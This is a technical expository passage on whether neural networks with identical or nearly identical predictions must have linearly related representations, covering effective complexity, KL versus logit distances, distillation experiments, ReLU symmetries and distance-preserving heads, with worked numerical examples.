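The log-odds therefore depend only on the part of the embedding in $\mathcal{M}$ and the part of the unembedding difference in $\mathcal{N}$. These subspaces always have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the model's *effective complexity*. Under the diversity condition, both subspaces are the whole space, so the effective complexity equals the width.

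For example, suppose the embeddings of a three-dimensional model vary only in the first and second coordinates, and the unembedding differences vary only in the first and third. Only the first coordinate contributes to the log-odds, so the effective complexity is 1, and a one-dimensional model could make the same predictions. The predictions fix the first coordinate up to a scale factor but don't constrain the second coordinate of the embeddings.

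According to the general theorem, two models make identical predictions exactly when they have the same effective complexity and compatible invertible linear maps relate their useful parts. One map relates $P_{\mathcal{M}} f$ to its counterpart in the other model, and a second map does the same for $P_{\mathcal{N}}\, g_0$. The remaining parts of the representations can differ in any way.

Two models of different widths can't make identical predictions if both satisfy the diversity condition, because their effective complexities would differ. If a wider version of GPT-2 made exactly the same predictions as the smallest one, at most 768 of its dimensions would affect those predictions, and the theorem would not constrain the others.

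The models still need the same labels, but language models often divide text into tokens differently. Marconato and colleagues only conjecture that a similar result holds for the tokens that two models share. They also point out that a softmax model gives every token a positive probability. Such a model therefore can't match the true distribution exactly if some continuations never occur in real text.

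### A worked example

Even under the diversity condition, two models with identical predictions can arrange their inputs very differently. Take a two-dimensional model with three labels, whose unembeddings are $(1, 0)$ for label a, $(0, 1)$ for label b and $(0, 0)$ for label c. We can build a second model from it with the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This multiplies the first coordinate of every embedding by 10 and the second by 0.1. The unembeddings change by the inverse factors, to $(0.1, 0)$, $(0, 10)$ and $(0, 0)$. The table shows four inputs.

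| Input | Original embedding | Stretched embedding | Probabilities of a, b and c in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 |
| Q | (1, −1) | (10, −0.1) | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 |
| R | (2, 1) | (20, 0.1) | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| S | (2, −1) | (20, −0.1) | 0.84, 0.04, 0.11 |

As in the cat-and-dog example, the two changes cancel in every logit, so nobody could distinguish the models by their predictions.

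Their geometry is very different. The embeddings of P and Q are at right angles in the original model, so their cosine similarity is 0. In the stretched model it is

$$\frac{100 - 0.01}{100 + 0.01} \approx 0.9998.$$

Cosine similarity would make P and Q look unrelated in one model and almost the same in the other.

The nearest neighbours change too. In the original model, P's nearest neighbour is R, at a distance of 1, while Q is at a distance of 2. In the stretched model, P's nearest neighbour is Q, at a distance of 0.2, while R is at a distance of 10. All four inputs change their nearest neighbour, so mKNN with $k = 1$ is 0. Linear CKA is about 0.24, and CCA is 1.

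This matrix changes only the scale of each neuron, but other matrices mix neurons. If $A$ has rows $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, one neuron of the new model is the sum of the two original neurons and the other is their difference. A neuron that responds to a single property in one model may therefore have no counterpart in the other. This theorem can't explain why researchers find matching neurons in separate networks when they do.

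### What identical predictions do fix

Invertible linear maps preserve some geometric relationships. Points on a line stay on a line, and parallel lines stay parallel. If a flat boundary separates two groups of inputs in one model, a flat boundary also separates them in the other, so a linear probe on one model has a counterpart in an equivalent model.

In a well-known example, researchers have found that the difference between the unembeddings of "easy" and "easiest" is often parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that, under the diversity condition, the two differences are parallel exactly when the log-odds of "easy" against "easiest" are a fixed multiple of the log-odds of "lucky" against "luckiest", whatever the preceding text. This relation depends only on the predictions, so if it holds for one model, it holds for every model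 that makes the same predictions.

Without diversity, the differences have to be parallel only within $\mathcal{N}$, and the rest of each vector is unconstrained. Yet researchers often see parallel differences when they plot the principal components of a representation, the directions in which it varies most. Marconato and colleagues find this surprising, because large variations in the unconstrained parts would dominate these plots and hide the pattern. They suggest that either the models satisfy the diversity condition, or the architecture or training algorithm favours a small part of the equivalence class. If the architecture or training is responsible, identifiability explains only some of the regularity.

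### Why the theorem does not predict neighbour overlap

The evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis comes mainly from neighbour overlap, but the theorem doesn't predict how much overlap there should be. Two models with identical predictions can share all their neighbours, as they would if $A$ were a rotation, or none, as in the example of the four inputs. The amount of overlap therefore can't confirm or refute the theorem.

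We can't derive neighbour overlap from identical predictions without a further reason to expect $A$ to be close to a rotation, perhaps combined with a uniform change of scale. The proof doesn't provide one, since it works for any invertible matrix. The theorem doesn't apply at all to a vision model and a language model, because they have no labels in common.

One response is that neighbour overlap is the wrong thing to measure. Nielsen and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should ignore exactly those transformations that leave a model's predictions unchanged. By this standard, CKA and mKNN are too strict. Kornblith and colleagues, by contrast, argued that a measure should ignore only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, partly because the relative scale of activations matters for what a network does.

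CCA ignores any linear map of the embeddings, as the theorem requires, but it can also miss a difference in predictions. In an equivalent model, the map for the unembeddings has to compensate for the map for the embeddings, and computing CCA separately for the two sets of vectors doesn't check this. If we stretch the embeddings in the example but keep the original unembeddings, CCA is still 1 for both sets, but the probability of label a for input P rises from 0.42 to more than 0.99.

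Changing the similarity measure doesn't explain the neighbour overlap that researchers have already found. If models share more neighbours than they would by chance, something has made their geometry more alike than identical predictions require.

### Early experiments

Roeder and colleagues tested whether trained networks come close to the linear relationship in the theorem, starting with cases where its assumptions nearly hold. They trained two small language models with two-dimensional embeddings on the Billion Word dataset and used linear regression to map one model's word embeddings onto the other's. The two sets of embeddings looked different before the mapping and nearly matched after it.

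They then built a classification task with 18 classes and two-dimensional representations, so there were many more labels than dimensions. The inputs came from a two-dimensional Gaussian, with 20 extra dimensions of noise to make the task harder. A trained network supplied the correct labels, and the two networks under test had the same architecture, so they could represent the correct answer. The mean CCA between the two networks rose to its maximum after about 4,000 training steps.

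Roeder and colleagues next used photographs from CIFAR-10. Given a patch from the top half of a picture, a network had to identify which of many patches came from the bottom half of the same picture. The similarity between pairs of networks, again measured with CCA, increased during training. It was also higher for networks with more training data and for those with more hidden units (from 64 to 8,192). The compared representations always had 64 dimensions, so the tendency of similarity scores to rise with the width of the compared layer can't explain the trend with hidden units.

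Roeder and colleagues' largest test compared four released GPT-2 models of different sizes on about 2,000 sentences. For every pair of models, they compared the last layers and three earlier layers using SVCCA, which keeps only the leading principal components of each representation and then applies CCA. The last layers were much more strongly correlated between models than the earlier ones, as they expected, since the theorem covers only the last layer.

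The GPT-2 result is weaker evidence for the theorem than it may seem. The four models have different widths, so they can't make identical predictions if they all satisfy the diversity condition. SVCCA is also an unreliable test of linear equivalence, because stretching a representation can change which components SVCCA keeps. In the four-input example, the leading component is the vertical coordinate in the original model and the horizontal coordinate in the stretched model. These coordinates are uncorrelated, so the SVCCA score with one component is 0 even though the models are linearly equivalent. A high score is therefore evidence that the models agree in their directions of greatest variance, which the theorem does not require.

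## Does the result hold when predictions are only nearly identical?

Independently trained networks almost never make exactly equal predictions, so the theorem can explain their similarity only if nearly equal predictions also imply nearly linearly related embeddings. Whether they do depends on how we measure the difference between predictions.

The obvious choice is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, because training reduces it. For two models with predictions $p$ and $p'$ it is

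$$d_{\mathrm{KL}}(p,p')=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p'(y\mid x)}\right].$$

If $p$ is the true distribution of the labels, the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p')$ is the amount by which the cross-entropy loss of $p'$ exceeds the lowest possible loss. A network with a near-optimal loss is therefore close to $p$ in KL divergence.

The sum weights each label by its probability. The unlikely token from the earlier example has a probability of one in a million in one network and one in a billion in the other. Its log-odds differ by about 7, but it adds only about 0.000007 to the divergence.

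### A small divergence with unrelated embeddings

Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence even though no linear map relates their embeddings. They start from a model whose unembeddings all have the same length $\rho$ but point in different directions. Each input's embedding is closer in angle to one label's unembedding than to any other, so the model predicts that label. To build the second model, they permute the unembeddings among the labels. Each embedding moves with the unembedding of its predicted label, keeping its length and its angle to that unembedding.

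An example with four labels in two dimensions shows the effect. Each label has one input, and the label's unembedding is $\rho$ times that input's embedding.

| Label of the input | Embedding in the original model | Embedding in the permuted model |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| b | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| c | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| d | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |

No linear map turns the middle column into the last. Such a map would have to leave $(1, 0)$ unchanged, so it would also leave $(-1, 0)$ unchanged, but the embedding for c moves from $(-1, 0)$ to $(0, -1)$. The mean CCA between the two columns is 0.5.

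As $\rho$ grows, however, the predictions become almost the same. With $\rho = 10$, both models give a probability above 0.9999 to a, the first input's correct label. They disagree only about wrong labels. The original model gives label c a probability of about two in a billion, and the permuted model gives it about 45 in a million. The KL divergence between the models is 0.13 for $\rho = 3$ and 0.0005 for $\rho = 10$, and it approaches zero as $\rho$ increases. The embeddings don't depend on $\rho$, so they never get closer to a linear relationship.

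The general proof rules out any continuous map from the original embeddings to the new ones, whether linear or nonlinear. This is because the proof includes inputs on opposite sides of a boundary between two groups whose embeddings are arbitrarily close together, and moving one group separates them.

Nielsen and colleagues also simulated pairs of models built in this way and measured them for increasing lengths of the unembeddings.

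| Length of the unembeddings | KL divergence | Mean CCA of the embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The divergence fell by almost four orders of magnitude while the correlation stayed near zero. This does not contradict the exact theorem, because the predictions still differ for every finite length.

A corollary extends the result to training. If every distinct input in a dataset has only one label, two models can both have a cross-entropy loss arbitrarily close to zero while their embeddings are far from linearly equivalent. Such a dataset has no optimal model to identify, because a softmax can't give the correct label a probability of exactly 1.

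Many classification datasets have one label per picture, so the corollary covers a common situation. Language is less clear-cut because several words can often continue a text, but Nielsen and colleagues note that usually only a few next tokens are plausible, so the probabilities of thousands of other tokens barely affect the loss.

### Language models with nearly the same loss

Near-optimal models can also differ in what they do. *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, a position paper (Reizinger et al., 2024), calls a property of a distribution *ε-non-identifiable* if another distribution within a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ lacks it. Its main example is in-context learning, a language model's ability to infer a task from examples in its prompt.

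The construction starts with an artificial source of text for which earlier work had proved that the ideal predictor learns in context. It changes that predictor's output only where a prompt contains $n$ worked examples followed by a question. There it makes the second most likely answer slightly more probable than the first, so the model now gives the wrong answer. Prompts with this structure become exponentially rarer as $n$ grows. The KL divergence between the two predictors is at most roughly $c^n$ for some constant $c$ below 1, so for large enough $n$ it is smaller than any chosen $\varepsilon$.

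This proves that a near-optimal loss doesn't guarantee in-context learning, but it doesn't show that training would ever produce the altered predictor. Reizinger and colleagues stress that real language models do learn in context.

They also trained small transformers on strings such as *aabb* and *aaabbb*, in which a run of *a*s is followed by the same number of *b*s. They then gave the models prompts that break the order, such as *abaa*, and checked whether the completed strings still had equal numbers of both letters. The training data contain no such prompts, so the ordinary loss doesn't constrain how a model completes them.

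| Training | Validation loss | Completions with equal numbers of *a* and *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 44% |
| With extra examples that break the rule | 0.0223 | 0% |
| With extra examples that follow the rule | 0.0199 | 83% |

The table shows that models with nearly identical losses can behave in opposite ways on unusual inputs. It doesn't measure how much models vary under ordinary retraining, because the extra examples were meant to make them differ.

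### A distance that counts unlikely labels

Nielsen and colleagues also looked for a distance that does guarantee similar representations. In the proof of the exact theorem, the equation for a label with a one-in-a-billion probability constrains the embedding as much as the equation for a likely label does. A suitable distance must therefore compare log-probabilities without weighting them by probability.

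Their *log-likelihood variance distance* first measures how much each label's log-odds vary across inputs:

$$\psi(y;p)=\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_x\big[\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y_0\mid x)\big]}$$

It then divides each model's log-probabilities by this spread and asks how much the difference between the two models varies from input to input:

$$t(y)=\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_x\left[\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{\psi(y;p)}-\frac{\log p'(y\mid x)}{\psi(y;p')}\right]}$$

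The largest such value over the labels is $t_1$, which also takes in the same calculation with the reference label $y_0$ in both numerators. Exchanging the roles of inputs and labels gives $t_2$. Two further terms, $t_3$ and $t_4$, are the largest differences between the models' spreads, for labels and for inputs. The distance is

$$d_{\mathrm{LLV}}=\max\{t_1,\;t_2,\;\lambda t_3,\;\lambda t_4\},$$

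where $\lambda$ is a small positive weight, set to 0.00001 in the experiments. Because the formula takes a maximum, a single unlikely label can make two models far apart. In the simulation with growing unembeddings, this distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence vanished.

To state the guarantee, we also need a measure of how dissimilar the representations are. Nielsen and colleagues take the vectors of log-odds $G^\top f(x)$ and $G'^\top f'(x)$ from the proof and rescale each coordinate to unit variance. They then find matching perpendicular directions with the largest covariance, average these covariances, and subtract the average from 1. The result lies between 0 and 1, and replacing a model by a linearly equivalent one doesn't change it. If $d_{\mathrm{LLV}} \le \varepsilon$, this dissimilarity is at most

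$$2M\varepsilon,$$

where $M$ is the number of dimensions. The same bound holds for the unembeddings. The theorem needs a slightly stronger form of the diversity condition, and the distance has to include every label except one.

The dissimilarity can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$. This threshold is 0.25 for two dimensions but only about 0.00065 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, where almost all of the 50,000 tokens would have to meet it. Nielsen and colleagues think a tighter bound is possible, because the dissimilarity they measured grows more slowly than the bound.

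### What trained networks do

They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional embeddings to test whether ordinary training produces dissimilar representations. The embeddings formed one cluster per class. Some clusters, such as trucks and automobiles, were neighbours in every run, but others changed places between runs. In one model the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. These two models had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean CCA between them was only 0.55.

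The rearranged clusters resemble the permutation in the proof, but the proof describes models with nearly identical predictions, and the KL divergence between these two models was about 1.1. When each picture has one correct label, the cross-entropy loss is the KL divergence from the label to the prediction. By this measure, the models were about as far from each other as from the correct labels. The experiment is therefore evidence that equal performance doesn't imply similar representations. It doesn't show whether trained networks with a very small KL divergence can also have dissimilar representations.

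Such rearrangements are also unusually harmful in two dimensions. If the centres of ten clusters are linearly independent, which is possible with ten or more dimensions, then for any permutation of them there is a linear map that undoes it. In two dimensions there usually isn't. Language models have far more tokens than dimensions, so high dimension alone doesn't guarantee that such a map exists.

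The distance between the CIFAR-10 models was about 1.55, which gives a bound of 6.2. Nielsen and colleagues therefore call the bound vacuous for these models. The bound always held for the simulated pairs and for networks trained on synthetic data.

In the synthetic experiment, networks classified points in a plane by their angle. The networks had three layers of 16 to 256 units and a two-dimensional representation, with 20 random seeds for each width. Wider networks had closer predictions under the new distance and more similar representations, and both measures varied less between seeds. The compared representations always had two dimensions, so the chance inflation of similarity scores in wide layers can't explain the increase in similarity.

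The trend appeared even where the bound was too loose to be informative, so the theorem doesn't account for it. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that larger networks' inductive biases, or tendencies to favour some solutions over others, promote similarity. They kept only networks with an accuracy above 90%, which excluded four of the 20 narrowest networks on the task with six labels and none of the widest. Even among the networks they kept, the wider ones may have fitted the task better, which could also have brought their predictions closer together.

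### Distances between logits

A follow-up replaces the log-likelihood variance distance with a simpler one. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, shift each model's logits so that they average zero for every input. If $u(x)$ and $u'(x)$ are the resulting vectors of logits, the squared *logit distance* is

$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2=\mathbb{E}_x\,\|u(x)-u'(x)\|^2 .$$

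It gives every label equal weight, whatever its probability. For two models of the same width $M$, they prove that

$$\text{mean CCA}\;\ge\;1-\frac{d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2}{M\mu_M}.$$

Here $\mu_M$ is the smallest variance of the logits along any of the $M$ directions in which they vary. The bound is therefore strong when the difference between the models' logits is small compared with the variation in every direction. If the logits hardly vary in one direction, even a small disagreement can make the bound uninformative.

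In the example with four labels, the squared logit distance is $2\rho^2$ and $\mu_2$ is $\rho^2$, so the theorem guarantees only that the mean CCA is at least 0. Its true value is 0.5. As $\rho$ grows, the logit distance increases while the KL divergence goes to zero, so only the logit distance reflects the difference between the models.

CCA treats embeddings and unembeddings separately, so the 2026 paper also introduces another dissimilarity. It uses the unembeddings of $M$ labels to build the matrix $A$ from the exact proof, then averages the squared error between $f(x)$ and $Af'(x)$ over all inputs and all choices of the $M$ labels. This dissimilarity is zero exactly when the predictions are equal, and the logit distance bounds it too. The bound is looser when the differences between unembeddings are small in some direction.

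### Can a probability floor rescue the KL divergence?

The counterexamples rely on probabilities close to zero, so one might hope to exclude them by assuming that neither model gives any label a probability below some floor $\tau$. In that case, Nielsen and colleagues prove that, for $\tau$ below one third,

$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2\;\le\;\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\mathrm{KL}} .$$

A small enough KL divergence then implies similar representations, but the required divergence is tiny. With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is at least about 23 million. With a divergence of 0.0001, the bound would still allow a squared logit distance of more than 2,000. Real models give most tokens much lower probabilities, which makes the factor even larger. A better proof can't help much, because the bound's dependence on $\tau$ is already the best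 possible up to logarithmic terms.

### Training a network to copy another

The same paper tests the practical difference between the two measures with *distillation*, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's predictions. Some students minimised the KL divergence and others the squared logit distance. The experiments used a synthetic task with seven labels, the 100-class image set CIFAR-100, and SUB, a set of generated bird pictures in 33 classes. Each result is an average over five teachers with five students each.

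| Dataset | What the student minimised | Accuracy | Mean CCA with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | KL divergence | 99.9% | 0.58 |
| Synthetic | Logit distance | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 48.0% | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | Logit distance | 49.3% | 0.76 |
| SUB | KL divergence | 93% | 0.42 |
| SUB | Logit distance | 92% | 0.99 |

On SUB, the researchers also trained linear classifiers to predict attributes, such as the colour of a bird's crest, from the embeddings. These classifiers were 92% accurate on the teacher, 72% on the students that matched logits, and 6% on the students that matched the KL divergence. Guessing would be 3% accurate. Two networks can therefore classify birds equally well even if a linear classifier can recover the attributes from only one of them.

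These results don't isolate the effect of a small KL divergence. On the synthetic task and SUB, the students that matched logits also ended with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it, so part of their advantage may come from easier optimisation. None of the experiments used language models. Matching all logits may also make a student copy noise in the teacher's probabilities for unlikely labels.

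The argument's third premise, that near-optimal models are close to the same equivalence class, thus holds for the logit distance but not in general for the loss that networks minimise. Yet researchers observe linear similarity between networks trained with cross-entropy. Nielsen and colleagues infer that other factors may produce this similarity, and suggest the early phase of training as one candidate.

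## Are the intermediate layers fixed as well?

The theorem for softmax models applies to the last layer, but most research on how networks work internally studies earlier ones. The nonlinear computation between those layers and the prediction can undo many more kinds of change to a representation than the final inner product can.

To see how many, we can split a network at an intermediate layer. The first part computes the representation $h(x)$, and the rest, the *head* $c$, turns it into the output $c(h(x))$. Let $q$ be any invertible function on the representation space. Then

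$$c(h(x)) = c\big(q^{-1}(q(h(x)))\big),$$

so a network with the representation $q(h(x))$ and the head $c \circ q^{-1}$ makes the same predictions. Unlike the matrix $A$ in the theorem, $q$ can be nonlinear. In two or more dimensions, it can move the representations of any finite set of inputs to any other distinct positions. The predictions alone therefore place no limit on how the distances between those inputs differ from one network to another.

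At the last layer, the unembeddings can undo any invertible linear change. At an intermediate layer, the next weight matrix can undo a change from $h(x)$ to $Qh(x)$ when $Q$ is invertible, as *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (2025) points out.

### Which properties do the predictions determine?

Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, gives a general test for whether a predictor determines a property of the representation. It starts from a set of admissible pairs $(h, c)$, such as all those that some architecture can compute. The pairs that produce the same predictor form a *fiber*. The predictor determines the property exactly when every pair in its fiber agrees on it, because all of those pairs give the same predictions.

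A representation is unaffected by mirroring if it is the same for a picture and its mirror image. Suppose the predictor gives the same output for both. If admissible heads never send two different representations to the same output, the two representations must also be the same, so the property passes the test for this set of pairs.

It fails if heads may ignore part of the representation. We can append a coordinate that is 1 if the object faces left and 0 if it faces right, and let the head ignore that coordinate. The predictions don't change, but mirroring now changes the representation, and a linear probe can recover which way the object faces.

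Sevetlidis did this with CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces, by appending 39 attributes that the head did not use. Probes for all 39 then reached a perfect AUC of 1 (guessing gives 0.5), an average of 0.137 higher than before. This result follows from the construction, so it isn't evidence of what trained networks contain.

A second experiment compared trained networks on Waterbirds, which contains pictures of water birds and land birds against water or land backgrounds. The networks had the same architecture but several different training objectives, and the experiment selected runs with similar validation accuracy and loss. Ordinary training gave a test accuracy of 87.7% and a representation that varied along about 36 directions. An objective with a bottleneck, which restricts the representation, gave 88.3% and about two directions. Probes for the background were 88.7% accurate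 on the ordinary networks and 82.1% accurate on the bottleneck networks. So networks that perform similarly can have very different intermediate layers, at least when their objectives differ. However, these networks didn't make identical predictions, so they don't belong to one fiber.

### How the architecture narrows the freedom

Real architectures can't compute every $q(h(x))$, so their fibers are smaller. A ReLU layer adds a bias to each neuron's weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero. As in any hidden layer, we can reorder its neurons without changing the network's output. We can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $\lambda$ and divide its outgoing weights by $\lambda$, because $\max(0, \lambda z) = \lambda \max(0, z)$.

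Mixing neurons usually changes the function. Suppose a pair of neurons has the values $(-2, 1)$ on one input and $(-2, -1)$ on another before the ReLU. The ReLU turns these into $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$, so the inputs still produce different values. If the neurons compute the sum and the difference of the original values instead, they have the values $(-1, -3)$ and $(-3, -1)$. The ReLU turns both into $(0, 0)$, and no later layer can recover the distinction.

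*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) describes this restriction with the *intertwiner group* of an activation function $\sigma$. The group contains every invertible matrix $A$ for which some invertible matrix $B$ satisfies $\sigma(Az) = B\sigma(z)$ for all $z$. For ReLU, these are the matrices that permute neurons and rescale each one by a positive factor. According to *Relative Representations* (2024), the matrices for GELU and sigmoid are also products of a permutation matrix and a diagonal matrix.

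*Relative Representations* suggests that these symmetries explain why networks with different initial weights learn similar representations. But a symmetry is just a change to the weights that leaves the function unchanged. To explain the similarity, we also need the converse, that two networks with the same function can differ only by such changes.

Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that if the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two, there is an open set of weight settings for which the function does determine the weights, and therefore every hidden layer, up to the order and positive scaling of the neurons. Because the set is open, all sufficiently close settings also have this property, so these settings are not isolated exceptions. This is a much stronger guarantee than the softmax theorem gives for the last layer,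 and it would imply that single neurons match.

*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) shows that when the weights are identifiable in this sense, a symmetry of the whole network also constrains each layer. Suppose mirroring a picture never changes a network's output. Then mirroring the first layer's weights leaves the function unchanged, so the new weights can differ from the old ones only by a reordering or rescaling of the neurons in each layer. Mirroring the picture can therefore only reorder or rescale each layer's activations. The appended coordinate from the fiber example can't occur here, because later layers would ignore that neuron, so the weights leading into it could vary freely and would not be identifiable.

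The converse doesn't hold for all weights. Grillo and Montúfar construct an open set of weight settings in which no neuron is removable, yet further changes to the weights leave the function unchanged. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that we can't check identifiability one pair of layers at a time. In its example, layers 1 and 2 are identifiable together, as are layers 2 and 3, but all three are not. Every output of the first two layers activates every neuron in the third. The third layer's ReLU then has no effect, so the next layer can undo any small enough linear mixing of the third layer's neurons.

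All these results assume that two networks have the same architecture and produce exactly the same output for every possible input, which separately trained networks almost never do.

In transformers, the *residual stream* adds another constraint. This is a vector $r$ that each block reads and then adds its own result to:

$$r_{\ell+1} = r_\ell + B_\ell(r_\ell)$$

If we replace $r_\ell$ with $Qr_\ell$, the residual connection carries $Qr_\ell$ past the block to the next layer. We therefore can't choose a different $Q$ for each layer just by changing the neighbouring matrices. We can preserve the function by using the same $Q$ throughout the network and adjusting every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream.

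Many language models also rescale the stream to a standard length before passing it to a block. Rotations and reflections preserve lengths, but stretching one axis doesn't, so this step excludes most other choices of $Q$. The neurons inside the blocks have their own symmetries. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) describes permutation and rescaling symmetries for residual blocks and convolutional layers.

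If separately trained transformers differed only by these symmetries, the matrix $A$ in the softmax theorem would be a rotation or reflection, apart from learned scale factors. The models would then have the same nearest neighbours. However, identical predictions don't imply that the weights are related by these symmetries.

### Different computations with the same function

Two networks can also compute the same function by different steps. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give a small example. Writing $\rho(x)$ for $\max(0, x)$, we have

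$$\rho(1-\rho(1-x)) = \rho(x)-\rho(x-1).$$

Both sides equal 0 when $x < 0$, $x$ when $0 \le x \le 1$, and 1 when $x > 1$. The left side is a network with two hidden layers of one neuron each, and the right side is a network with one hidden layer of two neurons.

| Input $x$ | Deeper network, first layer | Deeper network, second layer | Shallower network, hidden layer | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
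| −2 | 3 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | (2, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | (3, 2) | 1 |

The deeper network's first layer gives different outputs for −2 and −1 but the same output for 2 and 3. The shallower network's hidden layer does the reverse. So no function, including a permutation or rotation, can turn either layer's output into the other's.

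Zhang and Bölcskei prove that the axioms of a many-valued logic, which allows truth values between 0 and 1, generate all such equivalences between ReLU networks, apart from degenerate ones. For tanh networks, the only symmetries are reordering neurons within a layer and flipping a neuron's sign, which is possible because $\tanh(-t) = -\tanh(t)$. How far a network's function determines its hidden layers therefore depends on the activation function. Whether training produces different circuits for the same behaviour is a separate, empirical question.

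### When the head preserves distances

Nelson and colleagues ask how much the head distorts distances, instead of analysing the weights. If it hardly distorts them, two networks with the same outputs must have nearly the same distances in their intermediate layers.

Their condition is that, for any representation $z$ and any $z'$ close enough to it,

$$\frac{1}{1+L}\,\|z-z'\| \;\le\; \|c(z)-c(z')\| \;\le\; (1+L)\,\|z-z'\|.$$

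The number $L$ limits how much the head distorts small distances. If $L = 0$, the head preserves them exactly. If $L = 0.1$, it stretches them by at most 10% and shrinks them by at most about 9%.

The theorem also assumes that the head is smooth and never sends two representations to the same output, and that the cloud of representations is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its points. If all optimal networks have the same outputs, their intermediate representations then match up to a rigid motion (a rotation, reflection or shift) with an error of at most

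$$\varepsilon = c_D\sqrt{2L+L^2}\;\Delta.$$

Here $D$ is the number of dimensions of the representation, and $\Delta$ is the diameter of the cloud, the largest distance between any two of its points. The constant $c_D$ depends only on $D$.

The proof compares two optimal networks with heads $c$ and $c'$. Their outputs are the same, so applying $c$ and then the inverse of $c'$ turns the first network's representation into the second's. Each step changes small distances by a factor of at most $1+L$, so the two together change them by a factor of at most $(1+L)^2 = 1 + 2L + L^2$. By convexity, the same bound holds for all distances. By a geometric theorem from 2001, a map that nearly preserves all distances is close to a rigid motion.

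The constant $c_D$ is about 2.5 in one dimension and already 18.8 in three. For three dimensions, the formula gives the following bounds.

| $L$ | Bound on the error, as a multiple of $\Delta$ |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.08 |
| 0.0001 | 0.27 |
| 0.001 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 8.6 |

For small $L$ the error grows with the square root of $L$, so making the error ten times smaller requires an $L$ a hundred times smaller. The bound reaches the diameter of the whole cloud at $L \approx 0.0014$, when the head distorts distances by only about 0.14%. Adding dimensions doesn't lower $c_D$, and hidden layers often have hundreds of dimensions. The theorem therefore suggests that less distortion makes representations more alike, but for realistic networks it guarantees almost nothing about how alike they are.

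The condition is also hard to check. $L$ has to cover the worst distortion at any point and in any direction, but a sample of points gives only a lower bound on $L$. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge this and offer indirect evidence that common techniques such as weight decay and normalisation tend to keep a network's local stretching factors near 1. But even if every factor lies between 0.9 and 1.1, $L$ can be about 0.11, and the three-dimensional bound is then about nine times the diameter.

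The other assumptions are also hard to satisfy. A head that ignores a coordinate violates the left-hand inequality for every $L$, so the theorem excludes Sevetlidis's counterexamples by assumption. But a classifier has to discard most of what distinguishes two pictures of the same class, and its head may discard some of it. Classifier representations also tend to form separate clusters rather than the convex cloud the theorem assumes.

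### Which networks have identical outputs

The outputs have to be the same in every optimal network, and masked autoencoders can meet this requirement. These networks see a picture with parts hidden and reconstruct the whole. The average of all the pictures that fit the visible parts is the only reconstruction with the smallest expected squared error.

Nelson and colleagues also apply the theorem to earlier layers of language models and classifiers, treating the last-layer embedding as the output. This argument has a gap, because the softmax theorem fixes the embedding only up to an invertible linear map. In the earlier example, two models made the same predictions even though one stretched the embeddings by 10 and 0.1 along the two axes. If the final step before the embedding copies the previous layer in both models, both heads preserve distances exactly, so $L = 0$ and the bound is zero.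 But the two earlier layers differ by the same stretch as the embeddings, which no rigid motion can undo.

We can close the gap by using the logits as the output, shifted to average zero for each input, since identical predictions fix these shifted logits exactly. The head then includes the unembeddings, so $L$ has to account for any stretching they do.

### Removing the rotation with independent component analysis

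Even when the theorem applies, the representations can differ by a rotation, which mixes the neurons. Nelson and colleagues propose removing this rotation with independent component analysis (ICA). The first step, whitening, rescales each network's representation so that it has the same variance in every direction. This reduces any remaining linear difference between the networks to a rotation or reflection. ICA then rotates each representation to make its coordinates as independent as possible, usually by making them as non-Gaussian as it can.

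In the factor analysis example, where two independent uniform variables form a square cloud, ICA aligns the axes with the sides of the square. If two networks have clouds that are rotated copies of this square, applying ICA to each network separately gives the same axes, except for their order and signs. If the original representations matched up to a linear map with error $\varepsilon$, the new ones match up to order and sign with an error of at most $K\varepsilon + K'\varepsilon^2$, where $K$ and $K'$ don't depend on $\varepsilon$. The method needs a clear best rotation, which a round Gaussian cloud doesn't have.

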